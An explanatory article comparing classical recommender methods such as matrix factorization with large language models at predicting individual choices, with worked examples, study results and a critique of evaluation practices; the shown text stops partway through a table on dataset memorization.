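# Why classical recommender methods can still predict individual choices better than large language models

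## What does it mean to predict one person's choice?

A recommender system predicts which items, such as films, books, songs or products, a particular person will like or choose. It usually does this by comparing the person's recorded choices with those of many other people. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can instead read descriptions of the person and the items and guess from the text. In several tests from 2025 and 2026, the older methods predicted individual choices better than language models did. Language models did better where a system had few choices on record, or where people had written about what they like.

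### The table of users and items

Both approaches try to fill in the same table. Each row is a person, each column is an item, and each cell holds that person's response to that item. Here is a small invented one, with ratings from 1 to 5 stars:

| | *Alien* | *Heat* | *Speed* | *Amélie* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | ? | 1 |
| Ben | 5 | – | 4 | 2 |
| Chloe | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Dev | – | 5 | – | – |

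The task is to predict the rating Ana would give *Speed*. To test a method, researchers hide some known ratings and compare the method's predictions with them.

Real tables are much emptier than this one. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, released more than 100 million ratings for a public contest, the Netflix Prize. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) reports that the ratings came from about 500,000 customers and covered more than 17,000 films. A table of that size has about 8.5 billion cells, so about 99% of them were empty.

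Star ratings are explicit feedback because people state a judgment. Implicit feedback is behavior from which a system infers a preference, such as a purchase, a click, a search or an hour spent watching a show. It is far more plentiful but harder to interpret, since an empty cell in a table of clicks may mean that the person disliked the item or never came across it. People also describe their tastes in ordinary sentences, and *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026) treats such text as a record of preference alongside rankings, ratings and views.

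### Averages and neighbors

The simplest guess for Ana is the item mean, the average response of other people to *Speed*. Ben gave it 4 and Chloe gave it 2, so the guess is 3. A fair test must keep the target person's own answer out of that average. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), a study of language models as stand-ins for human participants, divides the participants into five groups and predicts each person's answers from the item means of the other four groups. When people pick one option instead of giving a rating, the equivalent guess is the popularity baseline, which predicts that everyone picks the most popular option and, like the item mean, uses no information about Ana.

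Ana's average rating for the other films, called the user mean, is 3.3. It reflects how generously or harshly she rates, but it is the same for every film, so it can't help predict which film she would prefer.

Collaborative filtering, a term from the early 1990s, means predicting a person's choices from the recorded choices of many people, without needing to know what the items are. Its oldest common form is the nearest-neighbor method, which Bell and Koren describe in *Improved Neighborhood-based Collaborative Filtering* as interpolating a rating from the ratings of similar users or similar items. Suppose we want to predict Ana's rating of *Speed*, which Ben rated 4 and Chloe rated 2. Ana and Ben both loved *Alien* and disliked *Amélie*, while Chloe's ratings were the opposite. If a similarity measure gives Ben a weight of 0.9 and Chloe a weight of 0.1, the prediction is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 ×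 2 = 3.8. Dev liked *Heat*, as Ana did, but contributes nothing because Dev has not rated *Speed*. The program can also do the same calculation with similar films, by finding those that tend to get similar ratings to *Speed* from the same people and averaging Ana's ratings of them.

Neighbor methods compare people by the films they have both rated, though, and in a table that is 99% empty, two people with the same taste may not have rated any of the same films.

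### Matrix factorization

Matrix factorization avoids the need for direct overlap by giving every user and every item a short list of learned numbers, typically 20 to 100 of them. The user's list is the user vector and the item's list is the item vector. The prediction is a sum of four parts:

prediction = overall mean + user offset + item offset + (user vector · item vector)

The dot stands for the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. The user offset is how far this person's ratings tend to be above or below the overall mean, and the item offset is the same measure for the item's ratings.

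Take a table with an overall mean of 3.5, a slightly harsh user with an offset of −0.2, and a well-liked film with an offset of +0.4. Let the user vector be (0.8, −0.5) and the item vector (1.0, 0.6). The dot product is 0.8 × 1.0 + (−0.5) × 0.6 = 0.5, and the prediction is

3.5 − 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 4.2

The overall mean and the item offset are the same for everyone. The user offset shifts all of one person's predictions by the same amount, so it cannot change which film ranks highest for them. Only the dot product depends on this person and this film as a pair. A second user with the same offset and the opposite vector, (−0.8, 0.5), would get a prediction of 3.2 for the same film, one star lower. The dot product is the model's estimate of the person-by-item signal, the stable part of a person's response to an item that neither the item mean nor the person's general level explains.

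The personal part of a rating is often small. Koren and colleagues observe that the offsets tend to capture much of the variation in ratings, so a predictor can score respectably while using almost nothing personal.

Nobody chooses the numbers in the vectors by hand. The program searches for values that make the following total as small as possible, counting only the cells that people have filled:

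sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + λ × (sum of the squares of all the learned numbers)

The λ term penalizes large values. Without it, the model would fit the noise in the few known ratings and predict the hidden ones badly. One common search method, gradient descent, goes through the known ratings one at a time and adjusts the numbers slightly to shrink each error. If the user in the example actually gave the film 5 stars, the error is 0.8. With a step size of 0.1, and ignoring the penalty and the offsets, the user vector moves by 0.1 × 0.8 × (1.0, 0.6), from (0.8, −0.5) to about (0.88, −0.45). The item vector is updated the same way, to about (1.06, 0.56), and the prediction rises from 4.2 to about 4.4. Changing the item vector also slightly changes the film's predicted rating for other users. The other common method, alternating least squares, holds the item vectors fixed while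 it solves for the best user vectors, then holds the user vectors fixed while it solves for the best item vectors, and repeats until the total stops falling.

Many papers call this model "SVD", after singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a table of numbers into factors. The name is imprecise because true SVD is not defined for a table with missing cells.

The entries of a vector have no labels, but they often have a recognizable meaning. When Koren and colleagues factorized the Netflix ratings, the first dimension ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films to serious drama and comedy with strong female leads, and the second from mainstream formula pictures to quirky independent ones. The model had no information about genre, plot or cast. *Recommendation with Generative Models* (Deldjoo, He and colleagues, 2024) remarks that this surprises people new to the field, and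 explains that the learned vectors will reflect a film's genre if genre helps to predict who likes the film.

### Cold start

Methods that ignore what the items are have a cold start problem, which arises when a user or an item has little or no recorded history. Someone who joined today has no ratings from which to learn a vector, so the penalty keeps both their vector and their offset at zero. The prediction for the film above becomes 3.5 + 0.4 = 3.9, the same as for any other newcomer. A film released today has a similar problem because nobody has rated it yet. A method that uses item descriptions can still make a prediction about it, and Koren and colleagues acknowledge that such methods have the advantage here.

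Papers define cold start differently. *A Technique to Model Product Information and User Reviews (MPIUR)* (2026) requires every item to have at least one recorded interaction, so it covers sparse items but not complete cold start. *Do LLMs Understand Collaborative Signals?* (Pouryousef and Montazer, 2026) counts a user as "cold" if their number of ratings is at or below the median, which includes half of all users.

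A person's preferences can remain hard to predict even after some of their choices have been recorded. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) includes a simulation in which users choose between answers from pairs of language models, and a program tries to identify which of ten models would suit each user best. With no recorded choices, the program picked the right model for 48% of users. After 40 recorded choices, it did so for 57%.

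### Putting a language model to the same task

A language model works with text, so the researcher has to turn the table into words. In zero-shot use, the model has only its prompt and no training on the task. In *Do LLMs Understand User Preferences?*, an early comparison from Google, Kang, Ni and colleagues (2023) wrote prompts that listed films a person had rated, each with its title, genres and stars, then asked the model to predict the person's rating of a new film as a single number. Some models replied with an explanation or no number at all, so the researchers had to add instructions against this. They also tried few-shot prompts, which include a few solved examples before the real question.

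Researchers use the term "zero-shot" in different ways. Kang and colleagues apply it to prompts that contain the person's past ratings. In *Rushes*, a Microsoft Research dataset of players' choices in branching stories, Xu, Leandro and colleagues (2026) use it only for prompts without any history and report prompts with history separately. Without the history, a language model can only guess what people in general would pick.

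Fine-tuning takes more work, because the researcher continues the model's training on recorded choices. Kang and colleagues did this in two ways. In one, the model chose among five classes, one for each star rating. In the other, it output a number, and training penalized the squared error, much as in matrix factorization. Other systems reduce the task to a yes-or-no question. *CURE* (2026) describes the standard setup, in which a fixed template holds the user's history and one target item, and the model learns to predict whether the user will interact with that item.

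These methods rarely work from the same information:

| Method | This person's choices | Other people's choices | The item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item mean | none | responses to this item | ID only |
| Matrix factorization | all in the training data | all in the training data | ID only |
| Language model, zero-shot, no history | none | only what its general training text contained | title, genre or full text |
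| Language model, zero-shot, with history | what the prompt includes | only what its general training text contained | title, genre or full text |
| Language model, fine-tuned on choices | what the prompt includes | the training examples | title, genre or full text |

Kang and colleagues included at most the ten most recent ratings in the language models' prompts, while matrix factorization learned from about 880,000 film ratings but received no titles. When one beats the other, the result reflects differences in both information and method. Kang and colleagues partly addressed the difference in information by building a conventional neural recommender that received the same titles, genres and past ratings as the language models. They also point out that the same film can have different average ratings on different platforms, and a language model cannot work out a particular platform's average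 from the title.

A ratings table of any substantial size will not fit in a prompt, so the language model cannot be given all the data the classical method has. Pouryousef and Montazer instead look up the users most similar to the target person and give the model those users' ratings, which are essentially the data the nearest-neighbor method uses. The fullest version of their prompt also includes each film's average rating and the number of people who rated it.

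### How researchers score a prediction

The candidate set is the list of items a model must choose from or rank. In *Rushes*, it is usually four options for what should happen next in the story. The measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of decisions in which the model's first pick matched the person's choice. On the 8,293 test decisions, picking at random was right 25.4% of the time, and the popularity baseline, which uses no information about the individual, was right 36.4% of the time. A personalized model therefore has to beat 36.4%, which is well above chance.

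Shopping and film sites have thousands of items, so many researchers test models on a shorter list. *A Technique to Model Product Information and User Reviews (MPIUR)* ranks each item a person interacted with against 99 others drawn at random. The choice of wrong answers matters as much as their number. *ReRec* (2026), which trains a language model to recommend items in reply to a request, normally uses 19 random wrong items. To test for personal taste, it uses three wrong items that also satisfy the request. If someone asks for a comedy from the 1990s, a model can rule out most random films without knowing anything about the person. When all four films on the list are comedies from the 1990s, the model has to use the person's history to choose between them.

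The usual measure for star ratings is root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Lower is better. If the predictions are 4.2, 3.0 and 2.5 and the true ratings are 5, 3 and 4, the errors are 0.8, 0 and 1.5, and the RMSE is about 0.98. Even tiny improvements can take a great deal of work. Netflix's own system had an RMSE of 0.9514 on the contest data, and the million-dollar prize required 0.8563, an improvement of less than a tenth of a star.

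Kang and colleagues tested classical predictors on 2,000 ratings from MovieLens, a film-rating site. Predicting the overall mean every time gave an RMSE of 1.16. Each user's past mean gave 1.02, the item mean 0.97, and matrix factorization 0.96, so most of the improvement came from the averages. On Amazon book ratings, the user mean (0.85) beat the item mean (0.93), and matrix factorization did far worse than either, at 1.80. Sparse data is the likely reason for the different order, since the book data had fewer than ten training ratings per user and the film data had about 146.

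When a model outputs a ranked list, researchers often use NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the items a person chose are nearer the top of the first ten. Each chosen item gets 1/log₂(rank + 1) points, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and about 0.29 for tenth. Items ranked below tenth get no points. The score is the total points divided by the highest possible total. If the person chose two items and the model ranked them first and third, the total is 1.5 out of a possible 1.63, so NDCG@10 is 0.92.

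A single choice from a candidate set can also serve as training data for chatbots. Xu and colleagues turn each choice among four options into three pairs, each containing the chosen option and one of the rejected ones. Developers use pairs in this format to train a reward model, which scores an AI system's responses as people would judge them, and then use the scores to train or steer the system. Developers care about individual prediction because people disagree about which response is better, and a single score for everyone tends to favor the majority's taste.

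## Where have classical methods beaten language models?

Classical methods have beaten language models on data as different as film ratings and choices in a story game. The margins are often small, though, and a language model won at least one recent contest.

### The *Rushes* experiment

In July 2026, Xu and colleagues compared classical recommender methods with language models on *Rushes*, their dataset of choices in branching stories. Each scene has pictures, video and narration, and the player's choice determines what happens next. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, wrote the six stories and their options in advance, so players who reached the same scene had the same options, though the wording varied slightly between players. The players were unpaid and came from Xbox Insiders, a program whose volunteers try out unreleased Xbox material.

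The dataset contains 44,226 choices by 8,167 people, or about 5.4 each. The researchers trained on the first 80% of each person's choices and tested on the last 20%, a total of 8,293 choices. For a typical player, any method therefore had only about four choices to learn from and one to predict.

SASRec, a neural network from 2018, learns from the same kind of record as matrix factorization but also uses the order of a person's choices. DeBERTa is a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned on pairs of story context and option. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, was not trained on the players' choices. Its input was the scene, the options and, in one version of the test, the player's earlier choices.

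| Method | Correct predictions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 37.7% | 36.7–38.8% |
| Popularity baseline | 36.4% | 35.4–37.4% |
| GPT-5 with history | 34.2% | 33.2–35.3% |
| SASRec | 34.1% | 33.0–35.1% |
| GPT-4o with history | 33.9% | 32.9–34.9% |
| GPT-5 without history | 30.9% | 29.9–31.9% |
| GPT-4o without history | 30.3% | 29.3–31.3% |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 30.0% | 29.0–31.0% |
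| Random choice | 25.4% | 24.5–26.4% |

Matrix factorization predicted about 290 more choices correctly than GPT-5 with the player's history, and the popularity baseline predicted about 180 more than GPT-5 did. Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, while adding the player's history raised it by more than three.

### Did GPT-5 fail to personalize?

Xu and colleagues call the shortfall an "engagement gap". They argue that because developers tune language models to be acceptable to everyone, the models may default to majority preferences instead of adapting to each person.

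The other results don't fit that explanation well. A model that always picked the majority's option would have matched the popularity baseline at 36.4%. GPT-5 scored lower, so it can't have done this consistently. Without any history, its guess at the general favorite was right 30.9% of the time, 5.5 points above chance, compared with 11 points for the popularity baseline.

A large part of GPT-5's shortfall may therefore come from not knowing what this crowd liked, rather than from failing to adapt to one person. The classical methods had trained on other players' votes on the same options, while GPT-5 had only the text. Xu and colleagues don't report testing GPT-5 with the vote counts in its prompt, which would have shown how much of the gap comes from the missing information.

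GPT-5's accuracy rose by 3.3 points when the prompt included the player's earlier choices, whereas matrix factorization beat the popularity baseline by only 1.3 points. The two gains aren't strictly comparable, because GPT-5 started from a lower score, which is easier to improve. The earlier choices may also have given GPT-5 hints about what players of the game generally like.

SASRec's score is also hard to reconcile with the explanation. SASRec trained only on the players' choices, with no tuning to please everyone, yet it did no better than GPT-5. Histories of about four choices probably gave it too little to learn from. DeBERTa also trained on the players' choices and did no better than GPT-5 without history.

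GPT-5's score may also depend on the wording of the prompt. Xu and colleagues print the prompts that generated the stories but not the ones that asked for predictions. Alexandre's *Agentic Taste Modeling* found, with newer models, that prompts can matter a good deal in this kind of task. The models had to predict which books, films, organizations and other things five Twitter users would endorse in July 2024, given an archive of each user's earlier tweets. For each user, about 80% of the items on the list had been endorsed by other people in the user's circle, so answering "neutral" every time was right about 80% of the time.

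With a plain prompt, every model scored below 80%. Alexandre then had an AI agent read the logs, find the mistakes and rewrite the prompt. After two rounds, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 85%. A language model's first score on a new prediction task can therefore be well below what the same model can reach with a revised prompt. The test did not include collaborative filtering, so it cannot show which method is better.

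### Did matrix factorization find personal taste?

Xu and colleagues take matrix factorization's lead over the popularity baseline as evidence of a personal signal in the data. The lead is about 110 choices out of 8,293, and the two methods' intervals overlap. If the scores came from two independent samples, the difference would be about 1.8 standard errors, just below the usual threshold of 1.96.

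Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference here, because both methods were tested on the same choices. A paired test, which counts only the choices that exactly one method got right, would usually be more sensitive, but Xu and colleagues give only a separate interval for each method.

The lead also comes entirely from one group of players:

| Players | Matrix factorization | Popularity baseline |
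|---|---|---|
| Played one story | 38.4% | 35.2% |
| Played two or more stories | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Among people who played one story, matrix factorization beat the popularity baseline by 3.2 points and the intervals do not overlap, which is fairly good evidence that it learned something beyond popularity. Among people who played more, the popularity baseline was slightly ahead. A method that learns about individuals should have a larger lead among people who play more, because they leave more choices to learn from. Xu and colleagues suggest that keen players may explore the game and make choices that depart from their own history. The breakdown may also contain an error. The interval for random guessing among the more active players is about three times as wide as the group's other intervals, as if it came from a much smaller sample.

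Matrix factorization was also right more often when the player had already made choices in the same story (38.9%) than when the player's only earlier choices came from other stories (29.1%). Xu and colleagues conclude that preferences depend heavily on context, so a taste for action in a science-fiction story may not carry over to a mystery.

A choice's position in the story could explain much of the same gap. A choice with no earlier choice in the same story is likely to come near the beginning, and early choices were harder to predict for every method. The popularity baseline predicted 30.5% of opening choices correctly, compared with 42.1% at the deepest point in the story. The data also contain few links between stories, because the average person played only 1.4 stories. Unless enough people have faced both of two options, matrix factorization can't learn that people who like one tend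 to like the other.

*Rushes* therefore gives good evidence that other people's votes on the same options predicted players' choices better than GPT-5 did from text. It gives much weaker evidence that matrix factorization modeled individual players better than GPT-5 did.

### Ratings of films and books

Researchers had seen a similar pattern three years earlier, with models that are now obsolete. Kang and colleagues tested three large language models without any training on the ratings: ChatGPT, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and Google's Flan-U-PaLM. They also fine-tuned smaller models from Google's Flan-T5 family. This table gives the error (RMSE) for the main methods, with the best of the three untrained models in each column:

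| Method | MovieLens films | Amazon books |
|---|---|---|
| Item mean | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| User mean | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.96 | 1.80 |
| Best zero-shot language model | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Fine-tuned Flan-T5-XXL | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Conventional neural recommender | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On films, all three zero-shot models did worse than the item mean. On books, text-davinci-003 easily beat matrix factorization, which had very few ratings per user, and also beat the item mean, but it did worse than the user's own average. Including three solved examples in the prompt increased the error on this measure for every model on both datasets.

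In this experiment, fine-tuning on recorded ratings made a large difference and mattered more than model size. The smallest fine-tuned model, with 250 million parameters, had an error of 0.92 on films, lower than that of Flan-U-PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters but was not trained on ratings.

Flan-T5-XXL, with 11 billion parameters, came close to the conventional neural recommender, which had the same information. It did slightly better on another measure, AUC, which is the probability that a model scores an item rated four or five stars above one rated lower. On books its AUC was 0.83, compared with 0.80 for the conventional recommender, and on films the two were almost equal. It also reached a good AUC with only a small fraction of the training data, while the conventional recommender needed at least one full pass through the data. The classical advantage in this study was mostly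 over language models that had never trained on the ratings.

AUC measures whether a model puts items in the right order, and RMSE measures how close its predicted ratings are to the real ones. A method can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose someone gave three films 5, 4 and 3 stars. A model that predicts 4, 3 and 2 has the order right and an RMSE of 1.0. A model that predicts 4.1, 4.2 and 3.6 has a lower RMSE, about 0.64, but puts the wrong film first.

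This distinction decided the result in Ng's *Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a 2026 study from Brigham Young University. The study compared four open language models with user-based collaborative filtering, a nearest-neighbor method. It used MovieLens data and held out ten films from each user's history for testing. Each prompt contained five, ten, or all of the user's other ratings, and the language model predicted a rating for each test film. The study then ranked the films by predicted rating.

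User-based filtering had the lowest rating error. It was also the only method with a positive R², so every language model had a larger squared error than always guessing the average rating would have. On the ranked lists, however, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B beat user-based filtering by a statistically significant margin on all three measures of agreement with the user's own order. Giving the model the user's full history improved its rankings more than going from five ratings to ten did.

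Ng describes the two approaches as having complementary strengths, but the comparison used fairly weak classical methods. It left out matrix factorization. It also didn't test ranking films by their average rating, so Llama's knowledge of which films are widely admired may account for part of its success. Someone who knows nothing about a user can still guess that the user rated *The Godfather* above a forgotten sequel.

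### Language models trained to recommend

Language models fine-tuned on recorded choices have not always beaten good classical methods. *Rushes* already gave one example, DeBERTa. *Do LLMs Benefit from User and Item Embeddings in Recommendation Tasks?* (2026) gives another, a Llama recommender that uses only text. Its NDCG@10 was 0.015 on music from the site LastFM and 0.009 on MovieLens films. SimpleX, a collaborative filtering method, scored 0.028 and 0.021, roughly twice as high.

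Language models did better in *RRCM* (2026), where BIGRec and D3, two recommenders built by fine-tuning a language model on recorded interactions, consistently beat SASRec. The two papers compared language models with different classical methods, so their results don't necessarily conflict. SASRec also did worse than a simple vote count in *Rushes*, which suggests that a model can beat SASRec without beating every classical method.

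*When LLM-Based User Profiling Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* (2026) compared user profiles written by a language model with a simple averaged profile in a working streaming service. Across all users, two versions of the written profile scored about 31% and 22% lower than the averaged profile on Recall@10, the share of relevant items that appear among the first ten recommendations. The written profiles did better only for users who tended to explore.

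### Contests with newer models

GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest language models, and a comparison using later ones had the opposite result. *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking* (Lyu and Xia, 2026) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, against SASRec and DCNv2, a neural ranking model from 2021. The data were Amazon reviews of films and television, video games, and books, and each method had to pick the next item a customer reviewed from a list of 20, 50, 100 or 200 items. The language models read the titles, categories and short descriptions of the customer's ten most recent items. SASRec and DCNv2 used item IDs and had been trained on the recorded choices of many customers.

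GPT-6-Sol had the highest NDCG@10 in all 12 combinations of product category and list length. On lists of 20 books, it scored 0.44 and SASRec scored 0.08. But that comparison is badly skewed against SASRec, because the researchers built each list from the right item and the 19 wrong items that SASRec had ranked highest. If SASRec had originally ranked the right item 150th, it would necessarily rank that item last on the short list. A random ordering of 20 items would score about 0.23 on average, so SASRec did much worse than chance.

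The lists of 200 are fairer. The test included only customers for whom SASRec had placed the right item somewhere in its top 200, so these lists were simply SASRec's own top 200 in a shuffled order. The NDCG@10 scores were much closer:

| Method | Films and TV | Video games | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.096 | 0.081 | 0.082 |
| DCNv2 | 0.075 | 0.054 | 0.062 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.043 | 0.047 | 0.071 |
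| GPT-6-Sol | 0.099 | 0.122 | 0.183 |

On films and television, GPT-6-Sol and SASRec performed about equally well, though SASRec put the right item in the top ten slightly more often (16.9% against 15.6%). GPT-6-Sol's score was about 50% higher than SASRec's on video games and more than twice as high on books. GPT-6-Luna did worse than SASRec in all three categories.

GPT-6-Sol's results on games and books are the best evidence here that a recent language model can beat a trained classical recommender without training on the data. They may understate its ability, since Lyu and Xia turned its reasoning off. But the model was sorting a list that SASRec had already picked from a catalog of up to 495,000 items, and the study included neither matrix factorization nor a popularity baseline. Lyu and Xia also caution that the models may differ in how familiar they are with the products. The language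 model was also far slower, typically taking six to nine seconds per customer on the longest lists through OpenAI's service, compared with about a thousandth of a second for SASRec on a single graphics processor.

How researchers build the list of candidate items can change which method performs better. In *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking*, Wang (2026) used lists that could miss the right item, as happens in practice. No language model tested, including DeepSeek-V4 (April 2026), significantly beat collaborative filtering on the study's three main Amazon datasets.

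## Do the usual tests measure individual preference?

The usual tests only partly measure individual preference. A method can get a low rating error from averages alone, which usually helps classical recommenders. A language model can look good on ranking tests because researchers put the right answer on the list it ranks, because it saw the data in training, or because they compared it with a badly tuned rival.

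### Averages that look like personalization

In Kang and colleagues' test on film ratings, predicting each film's average rating worked almost as well as matrix factorization. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Preferences in Personalized Recommendation?*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 Amazon ratings of books, clothing, kitchen goods and electronics. The average of a customer's past ratings and the average of a product's ratings both had lower errors than the language-model methods they tried.

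A test based on rating error therefore favors any method that has learned the averages, such as matrix factorization, over a language model that hasn't been trained on the ratings. If matrix factorization wins such a test, it may be no better than the language model at capturing individual preference.

Tan and colleagues built a benchmark called PerRecBench to remove both averages. They constructed it in five steps:

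1. Find a product that several people bought within a short period, so that all of them are rating the same thing.
2. Keep only people with more than 20 earlier ratings.
3. Subtract each person's average rating from the rating they gave this product. The result is their relative rating.
4. Keep a group only if the relative ratings of any two members differ by more than 0.6.
5. Ask the model to rank the people in the group by how much they liked the product, and compare its ranking with the order of their relative ratings.

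Suppose Ana gives a kettle 4 stars and her average rating is 3.2, while Ben gives it 5 stars and his average is 4.9. Ana's relative rating is +0.8 and Ben's is +0.1, so the correct answer ranks Ana first even though Ben gave more stars. The kettle's average rating doesn't help predict this order because it is the same for both.

The benchmark has 200 groups of two people, 200 of three and 200 of four. For each person, the model reads a few relevant past ratings and a short profile that a language model wrote from the person's history. Tan and colleagues had the model produce the ranking in three ways: by predicting each person's rating separately, by comparing two people at a time, and by ranking the whole group at once.

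The score is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the 19 models, averaging 0.18. If there are no ties, that means it ordered about 59% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest single result was 0.41, or about 70% of pairs, when GPT-4o mini ranked groups of two.

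Models did better when they compared people than when they rated them separately. Across all the models, the average tau was about 0.13 for pairs, 0.12 for whole groups, and 0.07 for separate ratings. One prompt from earlier research had a moderate rating error but still ranked people worse than chance, which is good evidence that measuring rating error is different from measuring personal taste.

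PerRecBench's main results cover only language models, so they can't show whether collaborative filtering would do better. Subtracting each person's average rating also doesn't fully remove their rating habits. If two people both give the kettle 5 stars and their averages are 4.9 and 4.0, their relative ratings are +0.1 and +1.0. The benchmark treats the second person as keener, though the two differ only in how they rate other products. A program that predicted the same rating for everyone would get this pair right, and it could score above zero overall if enough groups are like this.

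The 19 models are also old, dating from 2024, and there don't seem to be published PerRecBench scores for their successors. The closest newer evidence is *PMRecBench* (2026), which has 510 requests for clothing and films, each combining text with a reference image. It separately scores how well a model understands the request and how well it follows the person's known preferences. Adding the request to the person's history made models, including the stronger ones, follow the preferences less well, mostly because details of the request overrode them.

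Classical recommenders also have room to improve. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) found that MovieLens members predicted their own ratings better than recommender systems did. Some of a person's taste is therefore predictable but not captured by the systems, although people may also know things about a film that no ratings table contains.

### When researchers put the right answer on the list

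A language model can't process a catalog of 50,000 products for every customer. In practice, a fast method, often collaborative filtering, retrieves perhaps 100 candidates, and the language model reorders them. Some researchers skip retrieval and build a candidate set from the right item and a random sample of wrong ones.

Ranking the right item against a random sample of wrong ones, instead of the full catalog, can reverse which of two methods scores better. Suppose a catalog has 10,000 items. Method A ranks the right item 5th for 10% of users and 5,000th for everyone else. Method B ranks it 200th for every user. On the full catalog, A gets the right item into the top ten for 10% of users and B never does. If the test uses only 99 random wrong items, B will rank about two of them above the right one on average. B therefore places the right item around third and gets it into the top ten for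 almost everyone, while A still does so for only 10%.

A method can therefore score well on a short random list if it can predict roughly what kind of item suits a person, even if it can't pick out the exact one. Language models can often make that rough prediction from the titles alone. Wang notes that this bias is well documented and cites a 2020 paper by Krichene and Rendle on sampled metrics.

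Some tests don't guarantee the right answer a place on the list. Wang claimed in an earlier version of the study that nearly all research on language-model recommenders did guarantee this, but withdrew the claim after checking eight published test setups and finding that only two did.

Wang's main result is a limit on what reordering can achieve. When each user has one hidden item to find,

average NDCG@10 = (share of users whose item is on the list) × (average NDCG@10 for those users)

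The second factor can't exceed 1, so the average score can't exceed the recall, which is the share of users whose item was retrieved. When users have several hidden items, the best possible order puts all the retrieved ones first, because higher positions add more points, but items missing from the list still add nothing.

The limit turns out to be very low. Wang tested retrieval on eight datasets of products, films and news, and a list of 100 candidates contained only 2–19% of the items people went on to choose. On Amazon films the figure was 2.95%, so no model could score above 0.0295 by reordering that list. This table shows what happened when Wang took away the guarantee that the right item was on the list. The language model is Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, and the scores are NDCG@10:

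| Dataset | Language model, right item inserted | Language model, real retrieval | Fall | Collaborative filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | 0.086 | 0.0065 | 92% | 0.0050 |
| Films | 0.104 | 0.0067 | 94% | 0.0086 |
| Electronics | 0.097 | 0.0050 | 95% | 0.0042 |

The electronics data contained no product titles, so the language model saw only ID codes. When the right item was inserted, it still scored about as well as on the other two datasets, so its high scores in that column aren't good evidence that it understood the products or the customers.

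Inserting the correct item into a list also puts collaborative filtering at a disadvantage if that method chose the other items, for the same reason that Lyu and Xia's short lists put SASRec at a disadvantage.

### What happened with realistic lists

Wang tested several language models to see if any could improve on the order collaborative filtering had produced. On beauty products, the best of seven models without fine-tuning tied with it at 0.0051, and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 did worst at 0.0016. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned on other users' choices, did better than collaborative filtering on beauty products (0.0078) but worse on films (0.0051 compared with 0.0084). Lengthening the list from 10 to 200 beauty products raised recall from 0.8% to 12.9%, but GPT-4o mini went from 13% behind collaborative filtering to 54% behind.

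The language models in these tests were given the candidates in collaborative filtering's order, but not the scores behind it. Wang therefore ran another test in which GPT-4o mini also received each item's rank, collaborative filtering score and popularity, and was told it could use or ignore them. The model's NDCG@10 rose from 0.0032 to 0.0043 on beauty products and from 0.0090 to 0.0096 on films. Collaborative filtering still scored higher on both, at 0.0051 and 0.0098.

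GPT-4o mini improved mostly by changing the original order less. Kendall's tau between its ranking and the original order rose from 0.88 to 0.95 on beauty products and from 0.85 to 0.93 on films. Blending the two rankings didn't significantly improve on collaborative filtering either, even when Wang chose the weights using the test users.

These comparisons have very little statistical power. Wang tested 500 users per dataset but gave the language models only the top 30 candidates. The right item was among those 30 for about 16 users on beauty products and for five or six on films. For everyone else, the language model and collaborative filtering both scored zero no matter how the model ordered the list, so the test could easily miss a real advantage. On news articles, where recall was higher, the best language model scored 31% above collaborative filtering, but the difference still wasn't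 statistically significant.

The same problem affects results in the other direction. Wang reports that several models were significantly worse than collaborative filtering on films, with p-values as low as 0.0007. That is hard to reconcile with five or six informative users, because the signed-rank test Wang used could not give a p-value below about 0.03 even if all six scores moved the same way. In a repeat with 1,996 users, a language model was 2.8% behind, but the difference was not significant.

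Wang's study is therefore strong evidence that tests with a guaranteed answer exaggerate how well a language model would perform in use, but only weak evidence about whether it can reorder a realistic list better than collaborative filtering.

It also doesn't overturn GPT-6-Sol's win over SASRec on games and books. Lyu and Xia tested only customers for whom SASRec had retrieved the right item. Under Wang's formula, including the other customers would multiply both methods' scores by the same fraction, so GPT-6-Sol would stay ahead by the same ratio. Wang accepts such tests as a legitimate way to compare methods that reorder the same list.

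### Has the model already seen the answers?

An earlier version of Wang's study shows how much a leak can inflate results. It reported large gains for LambdaMART, a conventional ranking program trained on recorded choices. Wang then found that some of the test users' hidden items were in the training data. On toys, the program scored 12 times as high as collaborative filtering for users in its training data and slightly below it for the rest. The gains disappeared once Wang separated the two groups.

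Language models can have the same problem on a larger scale, because developers train them on huge amounts of web text and many recommendation datasets are public. MovieLens-1M, a set of a million film ratings, is the most popular. In *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?*, Di Palma, Merra and colleagues (2025) found that 17% and 22% of the 2024 papers at two leading conferences used it.

They tested for memorization by giving a model a film's ID number and asking for the title. The numbering is specific to MovieLens, so general knowledge of films isn't enough. GPT-4o gave the right title for 81% of the films. The researchers also gave models a user's ID and a film that the user had rated, then asked for the next film in the record. GPT-4o got 9% of these right. Finally, they had each model recommend films from a user's history:

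| Method | Titles recalled | Next films recalled | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 9.4% | 0.195 |
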